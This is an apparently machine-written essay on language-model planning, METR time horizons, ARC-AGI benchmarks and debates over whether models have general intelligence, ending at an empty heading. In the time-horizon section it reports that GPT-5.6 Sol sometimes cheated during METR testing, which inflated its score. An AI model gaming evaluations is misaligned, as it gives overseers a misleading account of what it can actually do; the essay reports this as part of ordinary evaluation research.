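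Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write both the estimate and the proof for each domain. A proof checker called Lean examined the result, and the model revised its work in response to errors. For a lift carrying passengers, the model's estimate was

$$h = 2W + R + F.$$

Each of the $W$ waiting passengers must get in and out, each of the $R$ passengers already aboard must get out, and the lift must visit each of the $F$ other floors where someone is waiting or wants to go. Suppose the lift is empty on floor 1, one passenger wants to go from floor 3 to floor 5, and another from 5 to 3. The estimate is $4 + 0 + 2 = 6$ actions. The shortest plan takes seven because the lift has to visit one floor twice. The method allows this slight underestimate.

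GPT-5.6 Sol produced accepted proofs for all 13 domains. Using its estimates, the system solved 281 of 900 competition problems, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading program for finding shortest plans. On 270 problems from three domains that had never been public, the system solved 67 and Scorpion solved 51. Scorpion uses a general method, while the model had studied each domain and practised on examples beforehand, so the result is closer to a comparison between Scorpion and a human expert who writes a custom program. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), a model instead wrote programs meant to solve every problem in a domain. In the basic set-up, Lean accepted proofs that the programs do so for 7 of 13 domains.

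These results refute the claim that language models can't plan by themselves, at least for fully described problems. Kambhampati's practical advice still holds, because a model's plan comes with no guarantee, and LeanPlan is itself a propose-and-verify loop in which the model proposes a program and a proof instead of a plan. Checkers also help weak models a lot. In *GAVEL* (2026), sending detected faults back to a small model, Qwen3-4B, raised its success on long tasks from 21.8% to 55.4%. A program that repaired the plan without consulting the model again reached 67.7%.

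### Carrying out a plan

Someone who has a correct plan can still make a mistake while following it. As with the Tower of Hanoi, if each step independently succeeds with probability $p$ and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance of completing $t$ steps is $p^t$. The length at which the chance of success falls to one half is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
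|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times as long, even though the gain looks tiny on a benchmark of short questions.

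One experiment tested execution alone by giving models the plan. Each model got a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it received a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing any reasoning, even the best model from the two families tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

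Accuracy also fell as the task went on, which the simple formula doesn't predict. When the researchers edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have made more mistakes, it then made more, an effect they call self-conditioning. One likely cause is that training teaches a model to continue the patterns in a text, so it is more likely to produce a wrong total after a list of wrong totals. Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

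When models could reason and received all the words at once, GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the simple formula, GPT-5 needed about 99.99% accuracy per step and Claude 99.95%, so a difference of about 0.04 percentage points produced a fivefold difference in length. The task is artificial, since sums can be done in any order and real work often lets people notice and undo mistakes. Still, the result supports the view that failures on long tasks such as the Tower of Hanoi don't necessarily mean that a model lacks a plan.

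### How long a task can models complete?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of real tasks by how long they take people. It pays skilled professionals to attempt well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The agent usually works several times faster than people.

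GPT-5's task-completion time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, is about 12 hours, and horizons have doubled roughly every 129 days since 2023. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even its enlarged task set as nearly saturated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

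The June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how unreliable such estimates have become. The model sometimes cheated during testing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The lower figure better reflects what the model can complete without cheating, though it may be too low if the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. As of October, METR had not published horizons for any newer model.

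An even chance of success isn't enough for most jobs. If failures occurred at a constant rate, an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of just under 4 hours at 80%, and about 10 minutes at 99%. But failures concentrate on particular tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an even chance, six successes in a row would happen on fewer than 2% of tasks. So GPT-5 must have consistently failed some tasks for reasons other than occasional slips.

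METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times are new to the project, like recent hires. Other benchmarks from 2026 show weaker results. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 17 models worked on computer tasks that took them an average of 89 minutes. The best model, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3% of the tasks, although many failed runs made real progress. In *LiveGeo* (2026), no model produced a correct multi-day itinerary more than 9% of the time, because every choice of place had to fit with all the others. An agent that made 15 such choices, each with an 85% chance of being right, would also succeed on about 9% of trips. Neither result contradicts METR's, since the tasks and scoring differ.

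### A kind of textual reasoning?

Planning for a fully described problem is best seen as textual reasoning, because each step is a deduction about what will be true after an action, and the whole solution can be written down. Models also became good at it through general reasoning training. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the 360 problems and GPT-5 solved 205, and Corrêa and colleagues attribute the improvement to such training. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer chains of thought when the names in the problems were random, as one would expect if it was working out the solutions.

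To carry out a long plan, an agent also has to remember what it has done, notice when something has gone wrong and judge when it has finished. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* identifies all three as needing improvement. These abilities fit Burnell and colleagues' label for planning, executive functions, better than Hendrycks and colleagues' label, reasoning, which suits making a plan.

Formal planning problems also leave out much of what makes ordinary planning hard, because they state every action's effects in advance. Someone planning a house move has to find out whether the sofa fits through the door. A plan that assumes it does can fail even if the reasoning is sound.

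## Can textual reasoning master an unfamiliar environment?

Language models can now work out the rules and goals of small, unfamiliar games from text alone, and the best win with fewer moves than the typical person. In March 2026, the leading models scored below 1% on a benchmark of such games. Part of the rise since then came from better models, and much of the rest came from test software that let models keep their earlier reasoning. Researchers therefore disagree about whether to credit such a score to the model or to the whole system.

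### Intelligence as efficient learning

Skill at a task can come from long practice or from trying every option, so it isn't a reliable sign of intelligence. François Chollet therefore proposed in 2019 that researchers measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If one person needs fifty games to learn to play chess well and another needs fifty thousand, the first is more intelligent by this measure, even if they end up equally good.

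*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) relates the idea to an older distinction in psychology between crystallised and fluid intelligence. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill someone has built up from problems they have already solved. Fluid intelligence is the ability to understand and solve new problems efficiently. The definition must include efficiency because a program with unlimited time could solve any puzzle by brute force.

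Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests based on this idea. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A benchmark can only sample the skills a person could learn, preferably with tasks that nobody could have practised.

### Grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) uses the same puzzle format as ConceptARC. The solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. The rules rely only on "core knowledge" that nearly all people share, such as the idea that objects persist and can move.

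In 2020, the winner of the first competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024, the top competition score was 53.5%. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ordinary language models remained poor at these puzzles even as they grew larger, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first evidence that reasoning before answering could improve performance.

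ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules. Each takes people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the original puzzles. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the test, language models without reasoning training scored zero and reasoning systems scored in single digits, although at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry scored 91.25% a year later.

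Some of this progress may come from practice. Google's Gemini 3 once referred to the colours "green (3)" and "magenta (6)" while solving a puzzle, although the prompt used only numbers and didn't say which colours they stood for. It had presumably learned this colour code from ARC puzzles in its training data. The foundation thinks models have in effect trained on so many similar puzzles that they need less fluid intelligence to solve the hidden ones. A company can produce such training data cheaply by having a model invent puzzles, solve them and learn from the solutions that a program confirms.

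### Puzzles without language

Case and Danger tested how far a program could get on ARC-AGI-2 with no language model, or any other neural network. Their program, AlexNot, looks for short programs that reproduce the example grids. The idea is that a good explanation compresses the data. Writing out a 30-by-30 grid in ten colours takes

$$900 \times \log_2 10 \approx 2{,}990 \text{ bits},$$

whereas "move every blue shape one cell to the right" takes far fewer. If a short rule turns every example input into the correct output, it is probably the intended one. AlexNot starts from simple pattern-matchers for things like objects and symmetry, then repeatedly varies and selects candidate programs, trading off their errors against their length.

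AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles, and each puzzle took 30 seconds of CPU time and cost $0.000035. Combined with the neural network that won in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. The network alone had scored 24% on the private puzzles, so the two probably solve some different puzzles.

This shows that some reasoning about new problems needs neither language nor training on text. The score is still far below the best competition entry's 91.25%, and AlexNot's designers gave it some help by choosing its pattern-matchers with such puzzles in mind. A language model has to learn the equivalent patterns itself, but it can then use them for many other tasks.

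### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, the solver has to find the evidence by acting, whereas a grid puzzle provides all of it at the start. The benchmark consists of 135 small games, each with several levels. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the controls do or how to win. The official prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," and otherwise explains only how to reply.

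Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action. The action can be pressing one of five keys, undoing the last move or clicking on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't matter. People see a coloured picture, while models receive the grid as text. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys and flowers.

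*ARC-AGI-3* divides the task into four parts. The player must explore, build a model of how the game works, choose a goal, and plan and carry out the steps to reach it. The planning tests in the previous section covered only the last part, because their problem descriptions stated every rule and goal.

The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It reserves 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. It made both hidden sets harder than the public set and different in kind from it. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two completed every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that for each game, some people can solve it, not that a typical person can solve them all.

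### A worked score

The score depends on the number of actions a player uses, compared with people who were also playing for the first time. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the model takes $a_l$, its score for that level is

$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

when it takes at least as many actions as the baseline. A faster model can earn slightly more than full marks, up to a limit. The baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the score is

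$$E = \frac{1S_1 + 2S_2 + 3S_3 + 4S_4 + 5S_5}{15}.$$

Suppose a model completes the first three levels and gets stuck on the fourth.

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 50 | 36% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | not completed | 0% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | not reached | 0% | 5 |

Its score for the game is $(1 + 0.5 + 1.08)/15$, or 17%. A cap also stops very fast play on early levels from making up for unfinished ones. Here the cap is $6/15$, or 40%, so it makes no difference. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

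Because of the squaring, a model that completed every level of every game with twice the baseline number of actions would score only 25%. A model can therefore score low even if it works out how to complete the levels. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so reasoning at length before each move doesn't lower the score.

### Scores below 1%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two later models scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively, on the semi-private games. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, using four times as many actions as the baseline, would score about 0.42%. The first level is an easy introduction, so these models learned very little.

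To find out why, ARC Prize examined 160 replays of the two models, mostly by having coding agents compare the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game. A person then checked the findings. The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus identified within six steps that one key turned a container and another poured or dipped paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan to turn the container the right way and then dip it to copy the target pattern.

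Models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout and wasted its moves testing that theory. Some models make a similar mistake when given an altered version of a familiar puzzle and solve the original instead, but here a passing visual similarity was enough to cause the error.

The third problem was that a model could win a level while misunderstanding how the game worked. Opus completed the first level of another game in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered from its mistake.

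When the models failed, Opus tended to settle on a false theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 often named the right idea and then moved on to others. In a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 noticed the mirror effect but went on considering Tetris, Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize regards this as a failure to condense observations into a theory. However, the test software discarded the models' private reasoning after every move, which could also explain why GPT-5.5 didn't stick with the right idea.

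### What the software threw away

OpenAI drew attention to this in July 2026, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. Weak reasoning didn't seem to explain the score, because Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. The conjecture is that in any network that stays connected when any one link is cut, one can choose loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. A general inability to play games didn't seem to explain the score either, because Sol had beaten commercial video games, including one released after its training data ended.

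OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two problems with the official harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, leaving only the list of past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, each of which takes up a character, so

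$$\frac{175{,}000}{4{,}096} \approx 43$$

grids would fill the entire space. After a few dozen moves, the model would start losing its record of what it had already tried.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept Sol's reasoning between moves, and the other summarised older parts of the conversation instead of deleting them. Sol no longer had to work out the game again on every turn. Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

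Neither setting contains any information about the games, so the model must have found the extra solutions itself. The higher score is also closer to human performance than it looks, because OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Sol still scored below that average, so lost reasoning can't explain all its difficulties. OpenAI changed both settings together in its main comparison, so their separate effects are unclear.

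### GPT-6 Astra

Two months later, GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score on the semi-private games was 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps private reasoning and summarises long conversations.

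The harness and the model both made a large difference. In the Standard harness, changing the model from Sol to Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%. Changing the harness, with Astra at its "high" reasoning setting in both, raised the score from 54.8% to 99.9%.

The results at other settings suggest what went wrong in the Standard harness. Astra scored 17.5% there with reasoning set to "low" but 35.2% with it set to "none", possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at "none". Once it could build on its earlier work, it didn't need long private reasoning for most of the games.

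Astra's notes in the Standard harness were unusually compact. For each game, it invented a shorthand that ARC Prize compares to algebra. One note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to two mechanisms that Astra identified by their colour numbers. Another, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records that the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely.

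The shorthand is still textual reasoning, because Astra writes down intermediate results as text and works from them. Little of it is ordinary language, though, which fits the earlier evidence that written steps help mainly by storing results. The shorthand also amounts to an explicit world model, since it records the objects, their states and what each control does.

In a separate test where Astra could run code, it turned such notes into software. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened in the game. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

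With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That median covers only people who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because it thought models would need far more exploration even when they won. Instead, once a model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person.

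Astra was much less efficient with money. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $18, including a bonus, for each game they completed.

A low action count also doesn't show how a model reasoned. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that comparisons with human action counts measure behaviour but don't settle whether the model has the underlying ability to adapt. A more direct test would change a rule halfway through a game and check whether the model detected the change and revised its theory. Practice on similar games may also have helped. The public games had been available for five months, and ARC Prize's account of Astra's results doesn't discuss whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. The hidden games differ from the public ones, which limits how much such practice could explain.

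### Newer models

By December 2026, several models had high scores, as the table shows. The figures for the last three come from Faisal.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter or similar |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private games | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
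| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

Smaller open models have also improved, with more help from software. The competition allows no internet access and only modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Its agents tested guesses about a game with short bursts of actions, then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. Nobody trained the model's weights on the test games, so everything it learned about them was in its context or its files. Written notes seem to be enough memory for learning within a single game.

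### The model or the system?

ARC Prize originally refused to use special harnesses for its official scores, because a harness can contain its designer's intelligence. As an extreme example, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It argued that a future AGI wouldn't need task-specific help with a new task.

*ARC-AGI-3* also reports evidence that hand-built harnesses help on some games but not others. It describes tests of harnesses that hired researchers built with three public games in mind, then applied to the other public games. With one of these harnesses, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success on games a designer has seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones. The example is weak support for that conclusion because neither game was among the three that the researchers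 had worked on, so the harness did carry over to one new game, though not to the other.

OpenAI replies that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation. Even a "plain" harness involves choices, such as deleting old messages. OpenAI had trained its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so testing them without it is a poor measure of how they perform in use. ARC Prize answers that a shared, minimal interface allows consistent comparison of models from different companies. Since September it has reported both kinds of result, clearly labelled.

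Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind favor testing whole systems. They expect isolating the core model to become less practical, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may not be separable. They add that the human brain also has connected modules with different functions. They admit that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the harness around it. Tools can also change what a test measures. For example, a history quiz no longer tests a system's memory if the system can search the web. They recommend at least giving the people in the comparison group the same tools.

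This recommendation helps interpret the ARC-AGI-3 scores. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, but they could remember their thoughts from a minute earlier. The Provider Adapter gives a model a similar memory but no information about the games, so the 99.9% is the fairer comparison with people. The 62.7% measures, more narrowly, whether a model can choose what to write down so that it can continue from its notes alone. That skill is useful for long tasks, but the human testers didn't need it.

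Other harnesses give the model more help. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al.) describes Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves, and use it to plan. Schema scored 99% on the public games with two Claude models in July 2026, before Astra came out. The team reported this score itself, and when the first model scored below 80 on a game, a stronger model tried again and the team counted the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from a baseline of 30% to 100%, though under different test conditions.

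People supplied Schema's method, although it is a general one that a scientist would recognise. The model's success shows that it could carry out each step, but not whether it would have thought of working that way. Astra's results are stronger evidence that a model can find its own way of working, since Astra developed its own notation and, when it had the tools, its own programs. Models may also need less of this guidance than designers assume. Tufa Labs, which won a mid-year competition prize with a small model that plays by writing Python, told ARC Prize that hand-crafted tools made its model worse and that letting it improvise worked better.

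### Why ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI

ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove that a system was AGI, and it still held this view after Astra's result. It calls the result a step-change and meaningful progress towards generalisation. But the real world is more complex and open-ended than the games, which each have a narrow format, deterministic rules and a fixed, reachable goal.

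The objection is sound and follows from Chollet's definition, which covers any skill a person can learn. Astra showed only that it could acquire one family of skills at least as efficiently as people, measured in actions. The games also suit a system that works through text, because a grid of 4,096 numbers captures everything on the screen and the game waits while the player thinks. Neither is true of learning to drive or to calm an angry customer.

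Most of the games also take people only a few minutes, so they test how someone grasps a new situation, not how they improve over weeks. Evidence on longer practice is only starting to appear. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game.

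ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test invention, with tasks that require coming up with a new idea rather than applying known ones.

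## Have language models already reached general intelligence?

Language models already have general intelligence if the term means broad and deep competence at mental tasks, judged the way people judge one another, but not yet if it also requires learning a job over months or deciding what to investigate. Four academics argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that language models have general intelligence. Their critics dispute some of the evidence, but much of the disagreement is about what the term should cover.

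### The case that they have it

In their comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks define general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary and rely instead on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't, however good they are at arithmetic.

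Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. No individual is perfect or has mastered every subject, so general intelligence can't require either.
3. It can't require a human kind of mind, because the brain is only one possible design.
4. We judge that other people have it from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
5. Language models show enough breadth and depth to pass if we judge them the same way.
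6. So language models have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The first is adequate conversation. In one Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any person achieves. Chen and colleagues say that models have reached the first two tiers and that requiring the third is too demanding.

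The second step is the most persuasive. A common definition of AGI is a system that can do almost everything a human can do, and Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, stresses the question of which human is meant. If the answer is a composite of the best experts in every field, no person who has ever lived would meet the definition.

### The objections they answer

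The table gives the main objections and replies. Chen and colleagues also discuss whether models lack a sense of self.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Models are "stochastic parrots" that only recombine their training data | They would then fail on new problems, but they solve some |
| They have no world model | Having one only requires predicting what would happen if circumstances were different |
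| They know only words | Language is our most powerful way of compressing knowledge about reality |
| They have no body | We would call an alien intelligent even if it only spoke to us by radio |
| They don't set their own goals | An oracle that speaks only when asked could still be intelligent |
| They need far more examples than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year |
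| They make things up | People also have false memories and state them confidently |

The chess reply assumes that intelligence is the skill someone ends up with. Chollet defines it as how efficiently someone learns, so by his definition the player who learned in one year is more intelligent, even if the two would draw every game.

The reply about world models proposes the right test, but the test is harder than the reply suggests. The taxi model described earlier gave good directions until a detour led to a place where its map was wrong. A model could likewise answer many "what if" questions correctly and still have a badly flawed picture of the world.

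A reader of Daily Nous points out that a philosophy professor can usually say which of their own answers are shaky. Models have been much worse at this, as their overconfidence on Humanity's Last Exam showed. This makes their fabrications different from human errors, but a weakness in one ability doesn't mean models lack the others.

### Is behaviour good enough evidence?

Several critics reject the fourth step. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also replying at Daily Nous, imagines a table that lists a good response to every possible message. A program that looked up its replies in this table would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that intelligence depends on more than output. We credit other people with it partly because we know they have human brains and aren't reading the answers off a phone.

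The lookup-table example shows that behaviour and intelligence are different things, but not that behaviour is poor evidence of intelligence. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{50} = 10^{250}$ possible messages of 50 tokens, and the visible universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. No real system could store such a table, so a model that answers enough new questions correctly must be doing something other than looking up the answers. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossibly large but cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can be much smaller. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

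Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, argues that people and models aren't comparable because only the human mind is a black box. Language models are known to work by statistical prediction of tokens, which Vannacci says explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. By this standard, establishing AGI would require showing that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for what it does. But no machine could meet that standard, since everything a machine does has some mechanism behind it. The standard also implies that people would stop counting as intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain.

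Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects more narrowly that engineers build language models to produce text that seems thoughtful, so treating such text as proof of thought is circular. This is a good reason to distrust the Turing test, and perhaps any test in which people rate how convincing an answer is. But it is a weak objection to evidence from proofs that software has checked. Salvaggio similarly concedes that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can.

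Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a third reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They point out that pigeons can learn to pick out photographs of people, including ones they have never seen, without being able to reason about people. They also describe an experiment in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

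Both examples show that a match on one task can mislead. But a pigeon would fail almost any other test, which is why Chen and colleagues insist on breadth. The researchers found the models' overconfidence by examining more of their behaviour, so the experiment is a reason to improve behavioural tests rather than abandon them.

### One missing ability

Someone could also accept all the evidence of skill but object that a single missing ability can disqualify a system, however well it reasons. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing long-term memories. The best argument for treating this gap as decisive is that people acquire most of their other skills through memory. A person who can't do something today can often learn to do it by next year, which is a large part of what makes people general.

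Chen and colleagues can reply that individual people have gaps too. David Duffy, another reader of Daily Nous, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that makes it hard to form new memories, and thinks such people are still generally intelligent. He seems right, which counts against the claim that general intelligence requires lasting memory. But these people gained their knowledge over decades when their memory worked. If a model's training is equivalent to those decades, the comparison supports the view that the model is intelligent now, but gives no reason to think it could learn a new job over time.

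This style of reply also uses a different person to excuse each gap. One can't move, another can't see and a third can't retain anything new. Helen Keller could neither see nor hear, but she could touch, move and remember. A text-only system without lasting memory has all these gaps at once, unlike any familiar human case. The gaps are smaller in the leading models of late 2026, which also take in images and can keep notes.

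### Test scores and open-ended work

On the day GPT-6 Astra was released, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, called it impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He felt vindicated that it wrote out symbolic models of the ARC-AGI-3 games, because he had argued for such models for nearly a decade. But he thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems on open-ended real-world tasks. Models do best where software can check the answer, which is not the case for most work.

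The longer reply with Quattrociocchi and Capraro argues that benchmarks isolate narrow skills and remove context, and that companies train their models on similar material, so a model can score well and still fail when conditions change slightly. The three critics add that models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and rely on people to set up and correct their work. Melanie Mitchell similarly writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that models still fail in strange ways on elementary problems, even though they have overtaken people in advanced mathematics.

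Some of these objections have weakened. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed AI solutions to open mathematical problems as quick recombinations of known techniques, applied to questions that were sometimes open only because few people had tried them. That description does not fit the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of it in November, after 167 years. The objection about long tasks is also weaker, given METR's estimate of a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

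Their economic evidence was never strong. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years and a finding that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. But firms can take years to reorganise around a new technology, so small effects so far may reflect slow adoption more than limited ability.

The point about robustness still stands. Even the best models did noticeably worse on the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam when they had to be right repeatedly across variants. Duraisamy responds by calling present systems "jagged" general intelligence, expert at some mental tasks and prone to fail at others. This describes them well, but it leaves open how uneven a system's abilities can be before it no longer counts as general.

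### Is there one thing to reach?

Others think the question has no single answer. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to Chen and colleagues, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities and says AI has it in one sense but lacks it in another. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that intelligence tests partly reflect what a culture values and teaches. Pupils who pass calculus today can do what almost no one could a few centuries ago, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than their ancestors. Chen and colleagues mention the view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in people, but set it aside as too far from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran objects that setting this view aside is the important step, and doubts that Alan Turing would have taken it.

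Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose dropping "intelligence" and measuring generality directly. Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that a system solves. They define its spread $S$ and generality $\Gamma$ as

$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h-\bar{h})^2\,\psi(h)\,dh, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average difficulty of the tasks it solves. A system that handles everything up to some level and then fails has a smaller spread than one with the same number of successes scattered among easy and hard tasks. This captures what people dislike about jagged systems, which an average score hides.

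The measure can't stand alone, however. If a system solves everything up to difficulty $H$ and nothing beyond it, then $S^2 = H^3/12$. With $H = 1$, its generality is about 3.5, and with $H = 4$ it is about 0.43, so the much weaker system gets the higher score. Someone also has to choose which tasks to include and how to rank their difficulty. That brings back the old argument about what general intelligence should cover, but lets people see exactly where they disagree.

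### Adapting as a scientist does

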